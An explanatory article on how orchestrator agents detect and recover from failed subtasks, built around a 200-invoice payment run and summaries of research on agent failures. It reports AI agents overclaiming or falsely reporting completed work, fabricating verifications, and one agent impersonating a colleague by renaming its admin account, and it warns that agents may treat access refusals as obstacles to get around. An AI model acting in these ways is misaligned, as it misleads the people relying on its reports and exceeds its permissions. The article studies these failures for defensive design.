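# Recovering from failures in multi-step delegated tasks: reassignment, escalation and graceful degradation

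## Delegated tasks and how they fail

Delegation means handing a task, or part of one, to someone else while remaining responsible for the result. Managers delegate to staff, builders to subcontractors, and AI agents now delegate too. An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, picks an action, such as searching a database or calling a payment service, and uses the result to pick the next one. An agent can split a large job into parts and pass them to other agents, ordinary software or people. Some of those parts will fail, often in ways that nobody planned for. Recovery means noticing such a failure and still delivering as much of the result as possible without doing new damage.

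The person or agent that hands over a subtask is the delegator, and whoever carries it out is the worker. An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task, assigns the parts to workers and combines their results. It is both a worker for the person who gave it the task and a delegator to the workers below it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness, the ordinary software that builds the model's input, runs its tool calls and keeps track of the run. The harness needs a separate name because it can fail even when the model does nothing wrong.

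Suppose a company must pay 200 supplier invoices by 17:00 today. The finance manager gives the job to an orchestrator, which hands six steps to workers: read each invoice, match it to a purchase order, check the supplier's bank details, pay, post the payment to the ledger, and email the supplier to confirm. The first three steps only gather information, so a mistake there does little harm until somebody acts on it. The other three have side effects, meaning changes outside the agent. Nobody can recall a payment or an email once it has gone out, but an accountant can reverse a ledger entry with another entry. One treasury officer is available if the orchestrator needs a human decision.

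### Fault, error and failure

The vocabulary for describing how tasks fail comes from dependable computing, the branch of engineering that studies when people are justified in relying on a system. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes three terms that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. A failure is the event in which the service a system delivers departs from the correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error, a definition qualified this way because somebody has to decide how far back to look for the cause.

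A smudged digit on a scanned invoice is a fault. If the worker reading the invoice writes down the wrong account number, the orchestrator's records contain an error. If the money then goes to that account, the payment step has failed. But the bank-details check may catch the wrong number first. Avižienis and colleagues point out that many errors never cause a failure, either because some redundancy in the system stops them or because nothing ever uses the bad part of the state. When a step is irreversible, like a payment, an error is easy to repair only before it causes a failure.

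How the three words apply also depends on which system is being described. A component's failure is a fault in the larger system that contains it, so the reading worker's failure reaches the orchestrator as a fault, which the orchestrator may or may not contain before the finance manager notices. Avižienis and colleagues conclude from this that the less provision A makes for B's failures, the more A is trusting B, even if nobody ever thought about it. So an orchestrator with no plan for a wrong answer from the bank-details worker is trusting that worker completely.

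A system can follow its specification exactly and still fail if the specification describes the job badly. For example, an orchestrator told to pay all 200 invoices follows its instruction when it pays two that a supplier sent twice, but the company needed the duplicates left unpaid.

### Crash, omission, lateness and wrong output

A crash, in which the worker stops, is the simplest kind of failure, but it can still be hard for the delegator to detect. Wang and colleagues scanned 58 recorded failures of Magentic-One, a system in which an orchestrator directs a web surfer, a file reader, a coder and a terminal agent. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter had rejected the orchestrator's request and ended the run. In 25 of those 26, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced, so anyone who read only the answer would have mistaken the crash for a reasoning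 error.

In an omission, the worker keeps running but never delivers something it should. Wang and colleagues describe an example from a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, then copy the code and start a server. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and waited. It reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting, until the run ended with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name.

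A late result is a failure even when its content is perfect. If the bank-details worker returns a flawless list at 17:20, the company has missed its deadline. Agents are prone to delays because their repairs take time. Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty.

Wrong output is the remaining kind, and with agents it often takes the form of invention. In one run an agent whose job was to verify some gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and reported the gyms as verified anyway. A wrong or missing result that a worker returns as if it were a success is a silent failure. (Avižienis and colleagues call this an unsignalled failure and keep "silent" for a component that sends nothing at all.)

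Wrong output seems to be by far the most common of these failures among agents. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems in full, and 72 ended with a wrong output and 23 with no answer. The failure began with a bad decision despite adequate information in 42 percent of the runs, a fabrication in 26 percent, and a misread or dropped observation in 11 percent. These figures need some caution because an AI model annotated the runs, no human has yet checked a sample of the annotations, and the tasks were question answering and programming in sealed test environments. But unless the true proportions are very different, a delegator that watched only for crashes and silence would have missed most of these failures.

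### Why recovery matters as much as accuracy

Suppose a task succeeds only if all N of its steps are done correctly, and each step is correct with probability p, independently of the others. The whole task then succeeds with probability p^N. Even with p = 0.99, this probability falls below one half at 69 steps.

The invoice run is much longer, with six steps for each of 200 invoices, or 1,200 operations in all. If each operation succeeds 99 percent of the time, about 12 invoices will contain an error, and the chance of a run with no errors is roughly six in a million. To have an even chance of an error-free run, the workers could make only about one mistake per 1,700 operations.

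The tasks people give to agents are also getting longer. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a second-hand account of new measurements by the evaluation nonprofit METR. In the same measurements, models were weaker on work that calls for judgement than on coding, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). This is discouraging for recovery, since deciding what to do about an unforeseen failure depends largely on judgement.

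Real agents' success rates don't follow p^N exactly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026, agents completed 46 percent of the company's internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. If a task twice as long were two independent tasks in a row, the second figure would be about 21 percent. The actual figure may be higher because some long tasks are easy, or because agents repair some of their mistakes. The published figures aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

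The p^N formula leaves no room for repair at all. Wang and colleagues therefore add a small model in which a run is always in one of three states. A clean run contains no error. A contaminated run contains an error that has not yet done irreversible harm. A failed run is past saving. At every step the run moves between these states with fixed probabilities:

| State now | Clean next | Contaminated next | Failed next |
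|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 − q | q | 0 |
| Contaminated | r | 1 − r − b | b |
| Failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Here q is the chance that a step introduces an error, b is the chance that an existing error causes failure, and r is the chance that someone finds and removes the error. Wang and colleagues set q = 0.03 and b = 0.05 for a run of 100 steps.

With no recovery (r = 0), every contaminated run eventually fails, on average 20 steps after contamination. The chance that a run has not failed by step 100 is about 0.11, and the chance that it is also clean is about 0.05. If r is 0.25, a contaminated run has a 0.30 chance per step of either recovering or failing, and five times out of six it recovers. The chance of surviving to step 100 rises to about 0.64, and nearly all of the surviving runs are clean.

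To get the same result in the same model without any recovery (r = 0), workers would have to make fewer than a fifth as many errors, with q falling from 0.03 to about 0.0056. Even weak recovery helps a lot. At r = 0.05, where an error is as likely to get fixed as to turn fatal, survival is about 0.31, almost exactly the same as from halving the error rate instead.

These numbers are illustrative. Wang and colleagues label them as computed, not empirical, and the values of q, b and r don't come from any measured system. The model also favors recovery by assuming that repairs take no time and never make anything worse. In practice, b would not be constant. In the invoice run, a wrong account number is harmless while the workers read, match and check, then becomes irreversible within a second when the payment goes out. A one-in-four chance of catching the error at each step therefore helps a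 great deal until the payment goes out, but hardly at all afterwards.

### Where agents differ from older systems

Engineers developed most of the standard recovery methods on systems such as databases and telephone exchanges: saving the state, trying again, undoing, and switching to a spare. Much of this carries over to agents, but Wang and colleagues identify three places where the old problems take a new form.

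Retrying a request can make an agent pay the same debt twice. When an ordinary payment program gets no reply from the bank, it can resend the identical request with the same identifying key, and the bank's system discards the duplicate. This makes the request idempotent, meaning that it has the same effect whether the bank receives it once or several times. An agent's model writes the request afresh, and may change "Harlow Limited" to "Harlow Ltd". If the software computes the key from the text, the two keys no longer match, and the bank's system treats the retry as a second payment.

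Stored state causes a different problem, because it can be intact and still wrong. A conventional integrity check establishes that a record hasn't changed since it was saved. That is mostly enough for a bank balance, but an agent's state consists largely of beliefs, plans and summaries in ordinary language, which can be false even when perfectly preserved. Wang and colleagues give the example of a summary in which "not checked" becomes "verified". If that happens to one supplier's bank details, no checksum will detect the error, every later worker will rely on it, and a restart from the saved state will restore it.

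Agents also cause effects in services they do not control. Suppose the orchestrator sends a payment and the connection drops before confirmation arrives, so the bank may or may not have paid. If the harness then restores a checkpoint, a state saved before the payment, this resets the agent's memory but does not reverse the payment, and the agent may well pay again. This difference is smaller than the other two, because distributed databases have always had the same problem, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, and so has every firm that sends money over a network. Agents add to the problem because the frameworks that run them often keep no record of which external actions the agent has already taken. The 95 failed runs provide almost no evidence of how often this does harm, because in 92 of them no agent touched a shared or outside system.

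### A proposed framework for delegation

Reliability engineering offers less guidance on who should hold which responsibility and what a delegator should demand before handing work over. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind try to address these questions together with the technical ones. They argue that delegation transfers authority and responsibility as well as dividing up a task, and that present methods rely on simple rules of thumb that cope badly with unexpected failures. In their framework, both humans and AI agents can delegate work or receive it.

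The framework has five requirements. A delegator should keep assessing a worker's current capacity, including its load and remaining budget, and not rely on reputation alone. It should be able to change workers mid-task. Workers should leave records good enough to distinguish incompetence from malice. Markets in which agents bid for work should let delegation spread to a very large scale. The whole network should have enough variety and spare capacity that one failure does not set off many others. Under the framework, irreversible steps such as payments should also have stricter limits, and a delegator could hand over a subtask only if someone can verify the outcome. A subtask that is too vague to verify has to be split further.

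Tomašev and colleagues report no experiments. Their five requirements are a proposal for how delegation should work, and it is not yet known whether agents that met them would recover better from failures. The market requirement seems the most speculative, and a company with six workers and a deadline can do without it.

Tomašev and colleagues expect AI agents to behave like people who accept an authority, carrying out a certain range of instructions without questioning them. If A delegates to B and B to C, a small misunderstanding at the top can then pass all the way down without any agent objecting. Wang and colleagues found something close to this in 59 failed runs from CaptainAgent, a system in which a manager agent assembles a team of specialists for each question. In 10 of those runs, the manager passed on a garbled or substituted version of the task, so the team worked on the wrong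 question.

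## Noticing that a subtask has failed

In the three-state model above, a run's survival depended on r, the chance at each step that someone finds and removes an error. Finding an error means comparing what a worker did with what it should have done. This is much easier if, before the work starts, the delegator writes down what the worker should do.

### Agreeing on a test before handing over the work

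In a task contract, the delegator and the worker fix in advance a test of success, limits on what the worker may do and spend, and a deadline. If the orchestrator tells the bank-details worker only to "check the suppliers' bank details", the worker could look up 180 suppliers, reply "all fine", and arguably have done what was asked. A better contract would ask for 200 rows, one per invoice, each giving the account number on the invoice, the account number in the company's supplier register, and whether the two match. It would let the worker read the register but not edit it, allow at most 600 lookups, and set a deadline of 15:00. A short program could then check most of the result.

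Under the rule that Tomašev and colleagues call "contract-first decomposition", a delegator should hand over only subtasks whose results someone can verify. The delegator keeps splitting a subtask until every part has a check, such as a formal proof or an automated software test. The contract also sets how often the worker reports progress, who inspects the work, and terms for cancellation and renegotiation, which protect the worker too. Because this takes effort, Tomašev and colleagues would exempt tasks that are short, predictable and unimportant.

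Splitting a task doesn't make everything checkable. "Is this supplier trustworthy?" can become "is it registered?" and "does its address match the register?", but a fraudulent supplier can pass both tests. The whole can also be wrong even when every part passes. If a supplier sends the same invoice twice, each copy passes the reading, matching and bank-details checks. Only a test on the whole batch, such as a check for repeated invoice numbers from the same supplier, will find the duplicate.

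Some evidence suggests that contracts would help. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs and judged that a contract or scope rule fixed at the start would have covered the error in 64 of them. But they judged this from recorded runs, and nobody reran the agents with contracts in place.

### A million steps without an error

One result supporting small, checked steps comes from the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 1,048,575 moves. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that made every move correctly using gpt-4.1-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model.

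In each call, the model received the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. The system asked for each move at least three times, and kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It also threw away any response that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), because both were signs of faulty reasoning. Roughly 10 percent of responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1 percent of shorter ones.

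To see why voting works so well, suppose each vote is right with probability p and there is only one wrong answer to compete with. If the winner must lead by k votes, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the vote picks the wrong move about once in a billion steps, and the chance of finishing the puzzle without an error is about 99.9 percent. With k = 2 that chance is about 35 percent, and with no voting it is practically zero. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only slightly more voting per step.

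But the pieces have to be small. If each agent made 10,000 moves before a vote, only about one agent in 22,000 would get the whole sequence right, even with p = 0.999, so the system would almost never collect three matching correct answers.

Most delegated work lacks some of the features that made this possible. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy in every prompt, so the agents only had to carry it out, and voting on individual moves would not have revealed a mistake in the strategy. A few lines of text described the whole state of the puzzle. The answers were short enough for a program to check whether two matched, which it can't do with two versions of an email. The discarded answers had no side effects. An orchestrator can ask three workers which account to pay, but it must not let all three pay. The method best suits steps like reading an account number from a scan, and it needs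 the workers' mistakes to be mostly independent, which they often aren't.

### Signs of trouble during the work

A success test applies once there is a result. A delegator with a deadline also wants to know earlier, and it has several signals to watch:

| Signal | What the delegator sees | What the signal misses |
|---|---|---|
| Missing heartbeat | The worker's regular "still running" messages stop | A worker that runs without achieving anything |
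| Timeout | No result by a set time | A wrong result that arrives on time |
| Missed progress | Fewer invoices finished than planned | Finished invoices with wrong contents |
| Loop | The worker repeats an action | Repeats that differ slightly each time |
| Overspent budget | More calls, time or money than agreed | Cheap mistakes |
| Failed check | An intermediate result breaks a rule | Errors that no rule covers |

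The agent that waited 81 turns for Alex Turner would have passed any heartbeat test because it kept reporting that it was waiting. A rule requiring some progress every ten turns would have caught the failure early.

Loops and exhausted budgets can be unreliable signs that a subtask has failed. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran 1,920 trials in which agents worked on simulated tasks such as booking travel or managing files, and broke one of their tools partway through most of the trials. Depending on the kind of fault, agents then called one tool at least three times in a row in 12.5 to 22.2 percent of trials. They made three identical calls in a row in less than 2 percent, because they usually changed the request a little, so a loop detector that looks for exact repeats would miss nearly all of this behavior. Kraishan also capped every trial at 15 tool calls. Agents reached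 that limit in about 25 to 32 percent of trials with a fault and 23 percent of trials without one. Exhausting a budget is still a good reason to stop an agent, but in this experiment it was only weak evidence that something had broken.

A system can also stop too late or too early. The survey *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that keep delegating to subagents, which delegate in turn, until the chain hits a depth limit or a timeout. It also describes systems that look finished but have stopped too early. For example, a coding agent's build process can end normally and leave a program that doesn't work.

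### Why a timeout is only a guess

If the bank-details worker doesn't answer, it may have crashed or be running slowly, its answer may have been lost, or the orchestrator's own connection may be down. The orchestrator can't tell these cases apart, so it may be wrong when it treats the worker as dead after a timeout.

The computer scientists Tushar Chandra and Sam Toueg gave the standard account of this problem in the 1990s. They described a failure detector as a component that lists which other components it suspects have crashed, and they judged it on two properties. Completeness means that it eventually suspects every component that has crashed. Accuracy means that it doesn't suspect components that are still working. A detector can trivially achieve completeness alone by suspecting every component, or accuracy alone by suspecting none. No detector can guarantee both perfectly when messages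 can take arbitrarily long. Chandra and Toueg also showed that a group of computers can reach agreement using a detector that makes mistakes, as long as most of the computers keep working and the detector eventually stops suspecting at least one working computer.

The delegator trades the two properties against each other when it sets the timeout. Suppose the bank-details worker answers 95 percent of requests within 30 seconds and 99 percent within two minutes. With 200 requests and a 30-second timeout, the orchestrator will wrongly suspect a crash about 10 times. A two-minute timeout reduces that to about two, but the orchestrator takes 90 seconds longer to notice each real crash.

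The harm from wrongly giving up on a step depends on what the step does and what the orchestrator does next. Giving up on a lookup wastes one lookup, but if the orchestrator gives up on a payment that went through and orders another, the company may pay twice. For steps with side effects, the orchestrator should therefore record a timeout as "outcome unknown" rather than "failed".

### Gray failure

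A component can also answer every health check promptly and still fail its users. Engineers who run cloud services call this gray failure. Suppose the supplier register replies to its monitor within milliseconds but returns an empty record for every supplier whose name contains an accent. The monitor shows a healthy service even though the worker can't get those suppliers' details.

Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, applies the idea to a personal assistant made of AI agents, which runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results to its owner by chat. Like earlier work on cloud systems, Wu traces gray failure to "differential observability", meaning that the application can detect a problem that the monitor can't. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 incidents, lasting between 13 hours and 60 days, in which the system was failing while every automated indicator looked normal.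 In one, a component looked for a registry file in three wrong places and ran for five days in a fallback mode that filtered nothing. The tests passed throughout because they relied on the same wrong locations.

The monitoring also failed. One script crashed on badly encoded text and stayed down for seven days, and 67 automatic checks had been running empty commands for months. Wu's remedy is to break the system on purpose from time to time and test whether each check detects the failure.

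When ordinary software has a gray failure, the user usually gets a slow response or none at all. An agent may instead write something convincing, which Wu calls "fail-plausible" behavior. In one of Wu's incidents, a logging bug saved a web error page where the assistant expected industry news, and the model turned it into an analysis of a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The owner received the analysis as a routine digest.

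A person reading the output eventually caught about 70 percent of these silent failures. That figure makes automated checks look worse than they are, because Wu included only incidents that automated checks had missed for a while. The study also covers only one system, and its owner and an AI collaborator classified the incidents. The study shows that such failures can last for weeks in a heavily tested system, but not how common they are elsewhere.

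### Wrong values without an error message

Wu's evidence comes from one assistant's history. Kraishan tested the same weakness experimentally by comparing faults that produce an error message with faults that don't. In the first group, a tool timed out, disappeared, or rejected a request because one of the tool's parameters had a new name. In the second, the tool appeared to work but returned a wrong value of the right type, such as a number changed by 20 to 60 percent or a list missing one item. Another model then read what the agent said next and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

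Agents noticed 91.3 percent of the faults with an error message and 58.8 percent of the wrong values. They also reported a problem in 26.8 percent of cases where the tool had worked correctly, so they probably flagged some of the wrong values only because they tend to report problems in general. The detection rate was within a point of 91 percent for all three kinds of error message, presumably because reading an error message takes no knowledge of the task. An agent can notice a wrong value, such as a fuel gauge showing more than the tank can hold, only by comparing it with something else it knows.

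Two obvious remedies didn't help. Kraishan added a line to two models' instructions asking them to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected. The detection rate for wrong values went from 60.6 to 59.6 percent. He also compared reasoning models, which write out a long deliberation before they act, with ordinary models from the same three families. The reasoning models changed their next action more often, but their fault detection rate was 9.3 percentage points lower. They recovered about as often as the ordinary models.

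None of the six models was among the strongest available by late 2026, and newer ones may do better. An agent that noticed a problem but didn't mention it also counted as having missed it. The judging model agreed with a human on 86 percent of the 92 trials Kraishan compared. The prompt result is the weakest, since it rests on one sentence and one family of models. In earlier experiments, a short warning did help when a model only had to judge a single result, so a checker with no other job may do better than a worker that is also trying to finish the task.

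*RITE* (2026), a test of shopping agents, classifies the ways a tool's output can be valid in form but wrong in content, including a near-duplicate of the right item, a changed attribute, a shifted number and out-of-date information. All of these errors could also occur in the invoice run. The register might return "Harlow Holdings" when the worker asked for "Harlow Limited", or the account that Harlow Limited closed last year. A program that checks only the length of the account number would accept both.

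### Evidence that nobody uses

The 95-run study by Wang and colleagues helps explain why agents miss so much. For each failed run, the annotator had to identify the earliest mistake that led to the failure and trace it to where the failure became visible. The annotator also recorded whether anything along the way contradicted the mistake, and whether anyone reacted. The annotator had to link every step in the record to a specific place in the log.

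In the 88 runs where Wang and colleagues could measure the timing, the median mistake occurred 18 percent of the way through, and the failure typically became visible after a further 67 percent of the run. This usually left a lot of time to notice the mistake. In 68 of the 95 runs (72 percent), something in the log contradicted the mistake before the run failed. In 60 of those 68 runs (88 percent), an agent received this evidence and did nothing about it. No agent mentioned it in 41 of the 60, and in the other 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on.

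An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs (31 percent), most often the agent that had made the mistake or its orchestrator, but no response fully removed the error. The typical response was a new plan that changed the next action but still relied on the same false belief.

These findings come from the same AI model's annotations, with no figures for how often humans would agree. Wang and colleagues could compare only one part with human work, because people had already marked the decisive mistake in the same 88 runs. The model's starting point was within one step of the human's in 52 of them, and more than half of the others were earlier, which is plausible, since the two were looking for slightly different things. (Finding the step responsible is a separate problem from noticing the failure.)

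A more serious limitation is that every run in the study had failed. Contradicting evidence is easy to spot once you know that the answer was wrong. Successful runs may also contain many observations that seem to contradict the agent's beliefs, because web pages disagree and searches return irrelevant results. Wang and colleagues judged that an independent reviewer who read the unused evidence could have caught the error in 74 percent of the failed runs, but they can't say how many successful runs the same reviewer would have stopped.

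### Workers that overstate what they did

The easiest way to find out whether a subtask succeeded is to ask the worker. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested how far a delegator can rely on the answer. They asked agents to review a set of files, for example to audit the security of a billing service, and compared each final report with the log of what the agent had opened. Twelve models completed 1,140 runs. All the files fitted into each model's input at once, and an agent got credit for a file if it saw a single line unique to that file.

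Even so, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9 percent of runs. In 80.4 percent of these incomplete reviews, the report was misleading. In about half of the incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete, and in another quarter or so it didn't mention the gap. Across all 1,140 runs, at most 37 percent of the reports with no mention of a gap came from complete reviews.

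Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 percent of them, compared with 32 percent for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed 77 percent, but their delegator would have known to look again.

Delegation didn't solve the problem. In a further 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required six models to use subagents or forbade them to. With subagents, the models opened more of the files. But when a review was still incomplete, 83 to 100 percent of the reports didn't disclose it, depending on the model. An orchestrator can make this worse by passing on a subagent's claim without checking it. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic has acknowledged this behavior in its Claude Opus 5.

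Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that look complete, though they don't test this. The rates they found probably don't apply to ordinary work, because they used only five scenarios and made them demanding after simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behavior. But they tested recent models in the software that people use, and every model was misleading in more than half of its incomplete reviews.

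Agents sometimes report that a task has succeeded when it has failed. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69 percent of the false claims it collected from coding agents (235 claims) overstated how well the task had gone. In one case, an agent ran 225 tests, all of which passed, uploaded its changes and reported that it was done. It had uploaded them to the wrong copy of the project, so the person who had asked for them did not receive them. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) rechecked ten repairs that agents in a working system had reported as complete and found that four had failed, though ten cases are far too few to estimate a rate.

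A delegator can check the log of a worker's actions as well as its answer. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) tested both checks on agents that extracted specifications from the datasheets of electronic parts. The researchers planted 50 failures by withholding tools the agents needed. Checking the answers alone flagged none of the failures, while rules that checked the log for tool use flagged all 50. That result was guaranteed because every planted failure involved missing tool use, and the same rules would pass an agent that copied accurately from the wrong datasheet. Checking the log can therefore reveal that work was never done, but the delegator still needs to test whether the work was right.

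### Most alarms can be false

More checking produces more false alarms. Suppose 10 of the 200 invoices are bad, and a checking agent flags 90 percent of the bad ones and 10 percent of the good ones. It flags 9 of the 10 bad invoices and 19 of the 190 good ones, so only 9 of its 28 alarms are real. A flagged invoice is therefore more likely to be good than bad, even though the checker is right 90 percent of the time.

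A better detection rate would barely raise the share of alarms that are real. If the checker caught all 10 bad invoices, 10 of 29 alarms would be real. Reducing false alarms would help much more. If the checker flagged only 2 percent of good invoices, about 9 of 13 alarms would be real. The share also falls as bad invoices become rarer. With 2 bad invoices instead of 10 and the original checker, only about one alarm in 12 would be real.

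The rates Kraishan measured for wrong values would give an even worse result. An agent that flagged 58.8 percent of bad invoices and 26.8 percent of good ones would raise about 57 alarms, 6 of them real. This is only a rough illustration, because the tasks were different and some of the problems agents reported in fault-free trials may have been genuine.

Whether 28 alarms are too many depends on what an alarm triggers. Nineteen unnecessary automatic comparisons with the supplier register use almost no resources, but sending those 19 invoices to the treasury officer takes up much of the time of the only person available.

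### Two checks may be little better than one

Adding a second check can catch more bad invoices. If each check misses 20 percent of them and the misses are independent, only 4 percent get past both. If a run has 10 bad invoices, an average of 0.4 go undetected.

But bad invoices that get past one check often get past another. If the second check still misses 20 percent of all bad invoices, but misses 70 percent of those the first one missed, together they miss 14 percent (0.2 × 0.7). That is 1.4 invoices per run, compared with 2 for the first check alone. The second check uses the same resources as before but prevents less than half as many errors as it would if the two were independent.

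Errors can coincide even on a task as uniform as the Towers of Hanoi. Meyerson and colleagues counted the moves for which the first two votes were both wrong. If the errors had been independent, one or two such moves would have been expected among the million. There were many more when the system accepted long and badly formatted responses, and discarding those responses removed only some of them. Even then, one move needed 18 rounds of voting, for no obvious reason. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the question between votes or using different models.

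Different models won't help if they all start from the same wrong information. Wang and colleagues found faulty verification in 44 of the 95 failed runs, and in 6 of those the original mistake was a garbled handoff. A verifier that receives the garbled task can correctly confirm that the team solved that version. Ten verifiers with the same instructions would probably agree, which would make the result look more trustworthy than it is.

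The second check should therefore use information that the first one didn't. If a worker misreads an account number on a smudged scan, a second agent that reads the same scan may well make the same mistake. Checking the number against the supplier register will probably catch the error, unless someone copied the register's entry from the same scan or a fraudster has changed it. For a large payment to a new account, the treasury officer can call the supplier on a phone number that doesn't come from the invoice.

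## Choosing the response

A delegator that notices a problem often has to choose a response before it knows the cause. Suppose the bank-details worker returns nothing for 12 of the 200 invoices. The orchestrator could ask again, give the 12 to another worker, call the treasury officer, or pay the other 188 and report the 12 as unpaid. The best choice depends on why the results are missing and how much harm a wrong guess would do.

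A delegator has seven main responses:

- Retrying: the same worker attempts the step again, perhaps with a corrected request.
- Undoing: a worker reverses or offsets what the failed step changed.
- Replanning: the delegator works out a new series of steps.
- Reassignment: the delegator moves the unfinished subtask to a different worker.
- Escalation: the delegator passes the problem to someone with more authority or knowledge.
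- Graceful degradation: the delegator delivers a smaller or lower-quality result that it defined in advance.
- Safe stop: the delegator ends the work in a state that does no further harm and that others can take over.

### Matching the response to the failure

Retrying helps if a service is down for a minute, but a worker that misunderstood the task will probably misunderstand it again. The table below gives a first response to each kind of failure, the condition that makes that response safe, and what to do if it doesn't work.

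| Kind of failure | First response | Condition that permits it | Next response if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief outage | Wait, then retry | A second attempt can't repeat a side effect | Use an equivalent service or another worker |
| Malformed request | Correct the request and resend it | The service rejected the first request without acting on it | Reassign to a worker that knows the service |
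| Stale information | Fetch it again from the source | Nobody has taken an irreversible step that relied on it | Consult a second source, then escalate |
| Wrong plan | Recheck the beliefs behind the plan, then replan | Enough time and budget remain for a new plan | Escalate to whoever set the task |
| Incapable worker | Reassign | A better-suited worker is free, and the first has stopped | Split the subtask, or deliver less |
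| Missing authority | Halt the step and ask someone who can grant permission | None: asking is always allowed | Leave the step undone and report it |
| Unknown | Pause all side effects and investigate | The investigation only reads and changes nothing | Escalate, or stop safely |

The conditions are necessary because a response can suit the failure and still do damage. If the supplier register goes down for a minute, the worker can wait and try again, since repeating a lookup changes nothing. If the bank's system goes down while a worker is sending a payment, the payment may or may not have gone through, so the orchestrator should ask the bank for its status before anyone tries again.

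In *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, Babu and Agrawal (2026) built an orchestrator that chooses its responses from a similar table. It first tries local repairs that use few resources, and replans, escalates or stops only if those can't work or the recovery budget has run out. This preserves work that is still good, so one rejected lookup doesn't require reading all 200 invoices again.

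Their table has no row for a worker that lacks the ability or the authority to do its task. Omitting authority is more serious, because a worker that treats a refusal as an ordinary obstacle may look for a way around it. If the bank-details worker can't edit the supplier register, somebody probably restricted its access on purpose.

### What sets off a change of plan

Tomašev and colleagues describe the choice of response as one stage in a repeating cycle. The delegator monitors the workers and their surroundings until a trigger appears. It then diagnoses the cause, compares possible responses, carries one out along the whole chain of delegation, and returns to monitoring. They list five external triggers and four internal ones:

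| Trigger | Example in the invoice run |
|---|---|
| External: the delegator changes the task | The finance manager adds a limit on the size of payments |
| External: someone cancels the task | The company decides to pay next week |
| External: a resource disappears or changes in price | The supplier register goes offline |
| External: a more urgent task needs the same resources | Payroll needs the payment worker |
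| External: a security system flags a worker's action | A worker tries to change a supplier's account number |
| Internal: a worker's performance drops | The bank-details worker checks 5 suppliers an hour, not 50 |
| Internal: a worker exceeds its budget or needs a larger one | The 600 lookups run out at invoice 150 |
| Internal: an intermediate result fails a check | The list has 188 rows where the contract asks for 200 |
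| Internal: a worker stops responding | The payment worker ignores a status request |

Several of the external triggers, such as a change in priorities, aren't failures. The delegator still needs to be able to stop a worker, save its results and move the job elsewhere, just as it does when something breaks.

The delegator must also decide how quickly to act. Tomašev and colleagues would let it compare options if there is time, but have it use a prepared response if the matter is urgent. When a security system flags the payment worker, the orchestrator should cut off the worker's access before looking for the cause. The response can also range from changing one worker's settings, to reassigning one subtask, to splitting up the whole job again.

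### Reversible and irreversible steps

In the framework, the choice of response depends on reversibility, or how fully someone can undo a task's effects. If a reversible subtask fails, the delegator may reassign it automatically. If an irreversible and highly critical subtask fails, the delegator must end it immediately or bring in a human. Tomašev and colleagues count drafting an email as reversible, but sending one, making a trade or deleting a database as irreversible.

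This rule is sensible for most of the invoice run. Reading, matching and checking leave nothing to undo, so the orchestrator can give them to another worker without asking anyone. An accountant can offset a wrong ledger entry, so that step can also go to another worker. A payment is irreversible and critical, so a failed payment goes to the treasury officer.

The confirmation email fits neither half of the rule. It can't be unsent, but a second copy would do little harm, so it isn't worth the treasury officer's time. The orchestrator can reasonably let a worker retry irreversible steps that hardly matter.

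The rule can also be too strict if the delegator applies it to the type of step and ignores what happened. For example, if the bank rejects a payment because the account number is one digit short, no money has moved, so a worker can correct the number against the register and resend the payment. The delegator should ask whether this particular attempt could have had an irreversible effect.

The choice is harder when it's unclear whether a step can be reversed. Suppose the bank holds payments in a queue before releasing them, and lets customers cancel any payment still in the queue. At 15:30 the orchestrator discovers that it sent a large payment to the wrong account at 15:10. It doesn't know whether the bank has released the money.

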